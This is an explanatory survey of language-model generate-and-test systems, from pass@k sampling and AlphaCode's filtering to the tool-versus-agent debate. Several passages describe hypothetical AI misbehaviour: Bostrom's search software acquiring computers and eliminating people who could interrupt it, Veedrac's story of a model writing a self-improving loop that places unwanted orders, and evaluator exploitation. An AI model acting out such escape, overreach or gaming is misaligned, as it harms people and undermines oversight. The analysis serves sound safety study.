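# Generate-and-test systems built around language models: from AlphaCode to AlphaEvolve

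## Generators, evaluators and search

A generate-and-test system built around a language model is a program that prompts the model for many possible answers to a problem, scores them and keeps the best. Often the program then prompts the model again, including the best answers so far in the new prompt. Since 2021, researchers have used such systems on tasks ranging from programming contests to open problems in mathematics.

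A language model writes text one small piece at a time and, on the simplest picture, never drafts two answers and compares them. A loop that generates many answers and tests each one can find answers that the same model almost never produces in a single try. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of repeated tries with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. They wrote 164 short programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check its outputs. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each. With 100 tries each, it produced at least one passing program for 70.2%.

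In *M$^\star$* (2026), the task was to write a program that manages a chatbot's memory of long conversations, scored from 0 to 1. Five single-shot programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.227, and the best scored 0.297. Twenty rounds of proposing, scoring and revising raised the score to 0.459. The paper attributes most of the gain to search. That seems right, but twenty rounds also allow more attempts than five, so these numbers do not separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

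In both cases the surrounding program does explicit search: it produces several candidates, compares their scores and chooses among them. The model itself may be a non-planning component, meaning that a single call to it does no explicit search, but this assumption needs testing. If it holds, it is hardest to decide whether to call the whole system an "optimizer", and people have long disagreed about whether that name fits systems made of such parts.

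### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes each step of generation. The model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

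The softmax contains an adjustable number called the temperature, T. If token i has raw score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Dividing by a large T shrinks the differences between scores and flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a customer-service assistant with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
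|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

As T approaches zero, the decoder picks the top token every time. A hundred calls with the same prompt then return the same text, at least under controlled conditions, and are no more useful than one. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied but lowers the quality of a typical sample. If three steps in a row had the scores above, going from T = 1 to T = 2 would make a text that needs the least likely token at all three steps about 70 times more probable, while the probability of the text made of the three top choices would fall from 0.26 to 0.09. Chen and colleagues found this trade-off in practice: for one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with 100, since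 with 100 tries only the best one counts.

The decoder gets its randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, so someone who controls the seed and all other conditions can reproduce a run exactly. Users of a commercial service rarely control those other conditions. The provider may batch a request with different requests, round numbers differently or change the model version, and any of these can shift the token probabilities. If one token changes as a result, the context changes for every token after it.

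### The parts of the loop

Every system of this kind has four parts. The *generator* is the language model in its role of proposing candidates. A *candidate* is one proposed answer, partial answer or program. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or rejects candidates: a test suite, a scoring program, a proof checker or another model call. A *selection rule* decides which candidates survive, and a *memory* holds the survivors. Ordinary code, the *scaffold*, connects the parts:

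```
memory = starting material, if any
repeat until the budget runs out:
    prompt     = build_prompt(task, memory)
    candidates = n calls to the generator with this prompt
    scores     = evaluator applied to each candidate
    memory     = selection rule applied to memory, candidates, scores
return the best candidate in memory
```

In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call programs that use a model in this way "meta-generators". They stress that many of these programs treat the model as a black box, sending it text and receiving text back without access to its internals. The simplest meta-generator, best-of-N, draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. It is older than large language models: researchers used it to parse the grammar of sentences in 2005.

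The four main designs fill in the same template differently.

| Design | What a candidate is | When the evaluator scores it | What goes back to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and filter | A complete answer | Once, when it is finished | Nothing |
| Tree search over partial answers | A partial answer | After each step | The surviving partial answers, for extension |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | Usually a partial answer, sometimes a complete one | At intermediate steps, at the end, or both | The branch that past scores and visit counts favour |
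| Evolutionary loop | A complete program | After the evaluator runs it | High-scoring earlier programs, often with their scores |

Sample and filter runs the loop once, with independent calls. Tree search generates and evaluates individual steps of an answer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model play a game that involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The generator proposes a first operation, the evaluator judges whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the scaffold extends only the more promising partial answers. If the evaluator can judge unfinished answers, an early mistake wastes one short step instead of a whole answer.

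MCTS also builds a tree, but it divides its effort between branches by their average past score and how often it has visited them. It passes each new node's score back up to that node's ancestors, so a discovery deep in one branch changes where the next attempt begins. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of MCTS that come close to evolutionary search, because every node is a finished solution and each branch from it is a rewrite of that solution.

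An evolutionary loop keeps its scored programs in a *program database* and draws examples from it for each new prompt. Most such loops make one model call per candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a persistent agent that designs and runs experiments on a program between evaluations. On two tasks and with three models, it found better programs than an otherwise identical version with the experiments switched off. The generator in that system is a loop of many model calls, so what one call can do no longer determines what the generator can do.

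### How far repetition goes

For independent samples the arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, which is the total probability that the model gives to all the texts that would count as correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

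pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model produces a correct answer once in a thousand tries on average, p = 0.001. With k = 1,000 samples, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so pass@k is about 63%. It reaches 50% at about 693 samples and exceeds 99.99% at 10,000. But if p is one in a billion, 10,000 samples have only a one in 100,000 chance of containing a correct answer, and if p is zero, no number of samples will help.

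The formula applies to one problem at a time. With Codex's average success rate of 28.8%, it would give near-certain success after 100 samples, but the measured rate was 70.2% because problems differ enormously in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which a single sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred samples almost guarantee success on the first two and give about a 39% chance on the third.

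To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success. Using the observed pass rate c/n to compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is simpler, but gives estimates that are too low on average. The curve flattens as the pass rate rises, so an unlucky batch of samples lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it.

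Once a scaffold copies earlier candidates into the prompt, the samples are no longer independent draws with a fixed p. Feedback is meant to raise p from one round to the next, but a badly chosen example can lower it.

### Selection in bits

The information an evaluator adds by selecting candidates can be measured in bits. Picking one item from N equally likely ones takes log2 N bits, so an evaluator that keeps one candidate in N adds at most that much to the result. This limit is about 10 bits for one in a thousand and 19.9 bits for one in a million. Doubling the number of samples raises it by one bit.

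In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a more general version, which is log2 of one over the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one a process achieved. The answer depends on what counts as a random outcome. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct answer, which is 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Choosing tokens at random would produce that answer about once in 10^94 tries, which is 312 bits. If the model produces it once in a thousand tries, the model accounts for about 302 of those bits and selection for the other 10. The loop therefore supplies only a small share of the bits, but without it the user would nearly always get a wrong answer. Bits measure how hard a result is to find but, as the forum post *How to measure optimisation power* objects, not how good it is. One solution can be vastly harder to find than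 another and only barely better.

The figure of log2 N is also a ceiling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies how far best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs away from the model's own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Earlier papers had given its value as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. For n = 1,000 it comes to about 8.5 bits, less than 10 because the best of a thousand draws does not always land in the top thousandth. The true value can be far smaller. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, ten samples yield the good one 1,023 times in 1,024, and the shift can never exceed one bit however many samples the program draws.

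Selecting in rounds can take far fewer samples than selecting all at once. Choosing the best of ten candidates six times takes 60 samples and adds up to 19.9 bits of selection, as much as choosing the best of a million once. The bits add up this way only if each round builds on the last winner and each improvement is as easy to find as the one before. The case for tree search and evolution over plain sampling depends largely on how often real problems meet these conditions.

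### Finding an answer and checking one

All of this assumes an evaluator that can tell good candidates from bad. If its scores are random, the candidate it keeps is correct with probability p, whatever the number of samples. Chen and colleagues measured an intermediate case, using a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. The model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests picked the winner, but 44.5% when the winner was the sample with the highest average token log-probability. Both methods chose from the same samples, yet selecting by log-probability gave only about a sixth of the improvement over a single sample that the unit tests gave. By 2024, researchers were studying how evaluator errors limit the value of further samples as a subject in its own right.

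Generate-and-test suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives the example of factorization, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them together to check is trivial. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku, along with cases where checking is about as hard as finding an answer, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet in one sentence that would take years to test. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links the gap between finding and checking to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. It also cites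 other researchers who found no gap for one model on a test of factual questions, and work in which models were better at generating than at verifying.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions by degree instead of just passing or failing them. The last property matters most to loops with feedback. A filter can work with pass or fail, but a program that builds on its best attempts must be able to rank failed ones.

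Wei also notes that people can make solutions easier to check by preparing in advance. Judging whether code is correct by reading it is slow, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking a new program takes moments. The evaluator then relies partly on the work of the people who wrote the tests, so a fair account of where a result came from has to include them.

### Before language models

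The scheme is about as old as artificial intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote two of the earliest AI programs, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, which UMBC ebiquity's *Allen Newell* page dates to 1956 and 1957. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) set out to explain the processes people use to solve problems. As Yao and colleagues summarize it, Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as search through a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are operations that modify them, with rules of thumb called heuristics suggesting which branch to try. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon defined a problem by a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones.

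Genetic algorithms search with a population of candidates instead of a tree. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe the classical version, in which programmers wrote the sources of variation by hand, such as random flips of single bits or crossover, which splices two candidates together. Most such changes ignore what the candidate means. Language models later offered a possible remedy. Among game programs, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue searched with heuristics that people had programmed. MCTS, also developed for games, could estimate a move's worth by sampling how play might continue. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2016, combined the two approaches by putting learned networks inside MCTS, one to propose moves and another to judge positions. These networks served as generator and evaluator in a search loop, but each had learned only one game. *Tree of Thoughts*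 later used one general language model for both jobs, with written instructions instead of task-specific training.

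## 2012 to 2022: can a system optimize when its model does not search?

Long before language models could write useful programs, people were arguing about whether an AI system could find excellent answers without pursuing goals of its own. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that it could. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One objection was that the charity assumed a very capable AI would be an *agent*, which acts in the world to maximize something. Karnofsky pointed out that most existing software is a *tool*, which works out an answer and displays it.

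### Tools that search

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. A tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The only difference is that a tool then displays A and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries A out.

Karnofsky's tool therefore does explicit search, much as best-of-N does. It is supposed to be safer because a person decides whether to act on the result. A script that returns the best program it has found, and leaves the user to decide whether to install it, is a tool in this sense. But while Google Maps can score a route without driving it, a loop that improves programs usually has to run each program to score it, so the calculation step itself involves some execution. Karnofsky addressed a similar worry, that a tool might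 need to act in order to collect data. He answered that the tool could treat its data set D as fixed, perhaps with a small set of pre-approved actions for gathering more, and otherwise just report what data would help. Running candidates in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, could be one of those pre-approved actions. The safety argument would then depend on the sandbox staying sealed as well as on a person checking the result.

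In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would face steady pressure to become agents, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes half the time of each decision, speeding up the software by a factor of s speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s), which never reaches 2. The owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the software gets faster.

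Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing what to compute next improves the answer. These choices count as actions even if they never leave the computer, such as which part of an input to examine or which data to train on. In text generation, for example, a program can pick the most likely next character every time, but it gets better text from beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising. It can do better still by scoring whole texts and running MCTS. Branwen counts all this as a move towards agency, whereas Karnofsky could still call the program a tool as long as it only prints the text, so much of their dispute about search is over the label.

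The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also leaves open whether a search with a fixed, narrow task would come to pursue broader goals. On this, Branwen quotes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes software that keeps searching until it finds a solution that meets its success criterion. Bostrom warned that if the software also plans how to search, it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. This can happen only if the software's search space includes such plans and they score well.

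Branwen considers even Google Maps a doubtful example of a tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the app's directions change conditions on the roads it measures. The route finder alone looks like a tool, but the route finder together with the company and its users looks more like an agent. Whether a language model looks like a tool or an agent also depends on how much of the system one includes.

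### Three definitions and one script

Suppose a delivery company wants a program that packs parcels into as few vans as possible. A script prompts a language model for ten programs, runs each on a set of past orders and counts the vans it uses. The script puts the best program so far into the next prompt and repeats this for fifty rounds. Assume the model does not plan. Is anything here an optimizer?

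*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest answer. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap.

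A single model call can easily fail this definition, even though it scores every token in the vocabulary and the decoder often picks one near the top. An image classifier also scores every label, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. If the call computes its scores without generating and comparing alternative programs, it fails the definition as a classifier does.

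The script meets the definition because its search space is the set of programs, its objective is the van count, and the comparison is explicit in the code. The search counts as "internal" as long as the system includes the script and the test orders as well as the model. If an employee did the same job by hand, pasting programs into a chat window and keeping the best, the employee would be part of the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues treat the best Go and chess programs the same way, as optimizers that their builders explicitly made by combining hard-coded MCTS with learned heuristics.

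"Risks from Learned Optimization" was mainly concerned with what it called a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that training has turned into an optimizer with an objective no programmer chose. The parcel script is not one, because somebody wrote its objective down. Having a written objective is less of an advantage if the evaluator is another model call, since much of the objective is then stored in a network's weights.

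The paper also has a small model of when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization and must spread them over N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a network that does x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of those bits. Each situation then gets a total of

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and let a network that does 10 bits of search cost 200. With ten situations, each gets 90 bits with the searching network and 100 without it. With a thousand situations, each gets 10.8 bits with it and only 1 without. Varied tasks therefore favour search at run time.

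Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search, such as MCTS, might reduce a network's need to learn its own search. This is plausible, but it follows from the formula only if we also assume that extra bits matter less once an answer is good enough. A script that keeps the best of 1,024 candidates adds at most 10 bits per situation whether or not the network searches, so in the case of a thousand situations, the searching network still adds an extra 9.8 bits.

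Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure that search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to push consistently towards a goal. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define".

#### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objected that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. A *selection* process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by the one it finally returns. A *control* process gets a single path through the world, and every decision on it counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try many trajectories and keep the best. It may use formulas instead of search, so it may fail the 2019 definition, yet it hits a small target.

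The parcel script is plainly selection. Demski describes a filter as the most basic form of selection, limited because it runs only once, and natural selection as a far stronger form because it repeats. Sample and filter corresponds to the filter, and an evolutionary loop corresponds to natural selection. The model call is closer to control. The model writes one program from start to finish, each token constrains the next, and in the simplest picture it cannot go back. It may do this very well without comparing any alternatives.

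Control and selection can also be nested. A chess program has to play a single game well, which is control, and it does so by searching through moves, which is selection. In the parcel loop, a controller instead proposes candidates inside a selection process. Demski observed that a good search algorithm needs something like a controller to decide what to evaluate next, because each evaluation uses resources. If evaluation takes almost no resources, the process can try everything. If it takes more than are available, the process has to produce one candidate and get it right. The more resources each evaluation takes, the more the result has to come from the model.

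Demski's distinction also affects how much to trust a count in bits. The bits credited to selection are counted over candidates the system actually generated, while the bits credited to the model depend on a comparison with hypothetical random text.

#### Returning to the target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by a system's behaviour rather than its internal structure. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting states, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so when disturbed. Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times 4x(x² − 2), the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, later steps correct the error, whereas most computer programs have no such tendency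 to recover. The basin is narrower than Flint suggests, since values between 0 and about 15.8 lead back to the square root of two, but values above about 22.4 make the guesses grow without limit.

The same test works on the parcel loop. Suppose that in round 30 someone replaces the stored program with one that gives every parcel its own van. The next ten candidates probably include something better, the script keeps it, and the van count starts to fall again. If the replacement is so strange that the model can only produce variations on it, the loop has left its basin. The loop also has the property Flint calls retargetability, because reversing one comparison in the script would make it maximize the number of vans just as effectively.

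It is less clear whether a single model call is an optimizing system. Flint says that a feed-forward network that finds faces in images is not one. But a language model takes hundreds of steps to write a program, so researchers could test it by corrupting half-written programs and counting how often the finished ones still work.

Flint also doubted that it is always possible to say which part of a system does the optimizing. A person trying to earn money needs a liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer for money. Perhaps the language model in a loop is also a complicated part that the system needs, but no more the "real" optimizer than the script is. Even so, an experimenter can swap the model or switch off the feedback and measure how much worse the results get.

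A review published with the essay points out that Flint's definition is close to that of an attractor, a standard mathematical idea, and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that without learning, the definition groups AI with pandemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's example of a non-agent is a tree. The parcel loop seems to be a fair candidate.

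| Definition | One model call | The script that keeps the best |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a high score on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No, if the model is a non-planning component | Yes |
| Selection among options (Demski) | No, it produces one program | Yes |
| Control along a single path (Demski) | Arguably, if it reliably writes good programs | Only in choosing what to try next |
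| Return to a target after a disturbance (Flint) | Unknown without an experiment | Yes, within limits |

An assurance that the model does no search is enough to determine the first two entries for the model call, but it does not change how any of the definitions classifies the script.

### Bounded services, or a loop that nobody planned

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a system made of such parts need not be dangerous, even if it is extremely capable. He described advanced AI as a collection of *services*, each of which performs a bounded task. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but it takes in a text, returns a text and stops. Some services coordinate others, and together they could automate even AI research, so the technology as a whole would improve without any single system improving itself.

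Drexler claimed that stronger optimization for a bounded task makes a system narrower, not that these systems avoid search. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers have removed everything that does not help it go fast. The claim requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes resource use and side effects. The parcel script as described meets only the first condition. It counts only vans, so a program that takes a week to run or deletes other files can win unless someone adds a time limit and a sandbox.

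Language models have weakened one part of Drexler's case. He expected cost pressure to strip out irrelevant abilities, so that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". A general language model can attempt both tasks, and can also write shell scripts. The limits on a service built from such a model therefore have to come mainly from the service's task, permissions and budget, rather than from what its parts are unable to do.

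In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagined how those bounds might fail. In the story, a very capable text predictor has no wants, keeps no memory between calls and cannot plan beyond what a person could think through in about ten seconds. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short shell script that queries the same model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

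The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes how it might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders if the user had run it. Or a later call might have returned code that improved the script, first by tracking the time left and then by recording results in a database. Eventually one branch, better organized than the rest, would have shut the others down. Veedrac argues that the optimization develops around the model and doesn't have to be the goal or plan of any single call. The model only has to be good enough at answering questions that its good answers include a loop.

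An earlier forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, contains a basic form of this idea. If someone asks a tool for the best plan for using their resources, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

The weakest part of Veedrac's story is the first script. It tries every idea on the list without scoring or comparing any of them, so it is not yet an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. As printed, it also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the requests for code would go out without one. Selection begins only later, when one branch compares itself with others, and many further calls have to go well before then. Veedrac admits that errors could accumulate and make the whole attempt fail. A plan for getting paperclips by tomorrow also has no test like counting vans on past orders, which takes seconds, and without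 a good evaluator the loop may do a lot without finding better plans.

Drexler and Veedrac both think that limited parts can add up to a very capable whole, but they differ over who designs the whole and how broad its task is. Drexler's argument depends on developers who define the task, restrict what each part can reach and keep those limits in place. Veedrac's depends on a broad request, a model able to write a working loop, and somebody willing to run that loop with access to the outside world. Veedrac accepts that it is easier to hold back when no agent is present, which is close to what Karnofsky said in 2012.

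### What later systems could test

In 2022 nearly all of this was argued without experiments, but several of the premises can be tested. One is that a single call does no search, and researchers have since looked for planning inside networks. Experimenters can measure what the loop adds by giving the same model the same number of calls with and without feedback. If Drexler is right about bounded tasks, running a loop for longer should make its candidates better at the task. If they instead get better at evaluator exploitation, which means scoring high through a fault in the evaluator, the task was not bounded in the way the developer thought.

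Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting depends on people continuing to read results before they use them. Branwen's argument implies that they will gradually stop, which affects how easy such loops are to oversee. To test Veedrac's scenario, a researcher could give a model a broad goal and a sandboxed command line, without mentioning loops, and record whether it writes a loop, whether the loop compares its results, and whether the loop does better than the model's direct answer.

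## 2021 to 2023: sampling many programs and filtering them

Sample and filter is the simplest of the four designs. In 2021 two OpenAI papers measured how much it helps, and in February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which used it to do about as well as the median entrant in programming contests. In 2026 an AI system outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, as Ginsburg reported in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The early systems are still worth studying because their models were weak enough, and their scaffolds simple enough, to show what each part did.

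### Codex and the trained verifier

The pass@k estimator has outlasted the model it was made for, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation, still uses it. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of an experiment equals the true value. For the hardest of the three example problems Chen and colleagues show, the true pass@100 is 39.4%. A batch of 200 samples contains no correct program about 37% of the time, one correct program 37% of the time and two 18% of the time. The estimator gives 0, 50% and 75% in these cases, and its average over all possible batches is 39.4%. The simpler formula gives 0, 39% and 63%, and averages about 33%.

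Computing pass@k requires running the real tests on every sample, which entrants in a programming contest can't do. They see a few example inputs with the correct outputs, and the contest then checks their submissions against hidden tests. Chen and colleagues imitated this with APPS, a collection of problems from contests and job interviews. They drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex, kept those that passed three examples from the problem statement, and measured how often a program from this filtered set also passed the full tests.

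| Difficulty | One unfiltered sample | One sample after filtering | At least one of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

Running each program on three short tests achieved most of what perfect selection would have. Codex did poorly on the harder problems because it hardly ever wrote a correct program at all.

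School mathematics problems have no example tests to run, so in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an evaluator. They collected 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and trained a version of GPT-3 further on the solutions. This generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the scaffold returns the one with the highest verifier score.

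With this method, a generator with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. But if the computation per token is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them with an equally small verifier takes roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model.

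Accuracy rose with the number of samples until about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain an incorrect solution that the verifier wrongly scores highly. This is evaluator exploitation, although no part of the system was trying to exploit anything. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer helped. The best number of voting solutions was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

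Cobbe and colleagues also found that producing one good answer and producing a good set of samples require different amounts of training. As they repeated the training data, accuracy with one answer kept improving, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 tries soon fell because the model had become overconfident and its samples covered too few approaches. They stopped after two passes through the data. When they varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggests that the quality of the candidates mattered more here than the quality of the verifier.

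### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

AlphaCode competed on Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests. A typical problem is a story several paragraphs long, and the entrant has to work out from it an algorithm that runs within a time limit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that could submit at most ten programs per problem.

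The generator had up to 41 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 past contest problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. All the training data was older than the problems used for evaluation. To check that this mattered, the researchers tried answering the validation problems, which they had set aside to measure progress, with stored solutions to training problems. This solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the two sets were split at random, and none when they were split by date.

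For each new problem, the scaffold sampled up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, and varied the prompt from sample to sample. During training, each prompt had included the problem's difficulty rating and tags such as "greedy" or "number theory", which hint at a suitable algorithm. Codeforces reveals these only after a contest, so the scaffold chose a rating between 800 and 3500 and some popular tags at random. Every prompt also labeled the solution to be generated as correct. The sampling temperature was 0.25, which is equivalent to 1.25 relative to the distribution the model had learned, because the researchers had divided the model's raw scores by 0.2 during training.

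Random tags helped even though the model followed them. On one problem with a neat solution from number theory, about 2,000 samples with the tag "number theory" included 29 correct programs, against 9 with the tag "brute force". Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing tags, using a model with a billion parameters and 1,024 samples per problem. The model solved 13.5% of problems when every sample got new random tags, which spread the samples over many approaches. It solved 13.3% with the true tags and 11.9% with a single random set for all the samples on a problem.

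The scaffold then ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that gave a wrong output. This removed about 99% of the samples. On about 10% of problems, no sample passed.

On other problems the filter left thousands of programs, many of which did the same thing in different code. Submitting two programs that behave alike wastes one of the ten attempts. DeepMind had therefore trained another model to write test inputs from a problem description. The scaffold ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. The correct outputs were unknown, but clustering doesn't require them. The scaffold then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it had used its ten attempts.

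Starting with the largest cluster works because all correct programs give the same output when an input has one right answer, however differently they are written, while wrong programs can fail in many ways. Suppose 20% of the surviving programs are correct and the rest divide evenly among 40 different mistakes. Each wrong cluster then holds 2% of the programs. The correct cluster is ten times as large, so the first submission succeeds, whereas a program picked at random would fail 80% of the time.

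The argument fails if many samples share one misreading of the problem, because the largest cluster is then wrong. It is also weaker for problems that accept several answers, which made up about a quarter of the validation set. An invented input can also break the problem's rules, and correct programs may then give different outputs and end up in separate clusters.

Going from a million programs to ten keeps one in 100,000, which is about 16.6 bits of selection. For the largest model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed the example tests, so the filter accounts for about 7.1 of those bits, and choosing ten of the remaining 7,300 programs accounts for the other 9.5. Although this second step is the larger reduction, choosing by cluster instead of at random raised the share of validation problems solved only from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million samples. Without the filter, extra samples would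 have been useless. Even with clustering, Li and colleagues found a large gap between the problems AlphaCode solved and those for which at least one of its samples was correct.

### What a million samples bought

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated live entry with 7,500 of Google's AI chips and submitted the chosen programs after the contests ended. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, ranging from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9% in individual contests. It averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem. In two repeat runs, removing the limit of ten submissions per problem improved the average rank only from about the top 51% to the top 49%, while submissions per solved problem rose to 28.8.

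DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) calls the result "far from winning competitions". It also quotes Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, who had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm. AlphaCode could sometimes do this, but mostly on easy problems. With 100,000 samples, its largest model solved 62% of the validation problems in the lowest difficulty band and 17% in the next.

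The validation problems also show how the solve rate grows with the number of samples. All the figures below allow ten submissions per problem.

| Samples per problem | 9 billion parameters | 41 billion parameters | 41 billion, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

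The solve rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. For the 41-billion-parameter model without clustering, each tenfold increase in samples adds about five percentage points. At that rate, going from 34% to 50% would take more than a billion samples per problem, and probably many more, because the gains shrink slightly at the highest sample counts.

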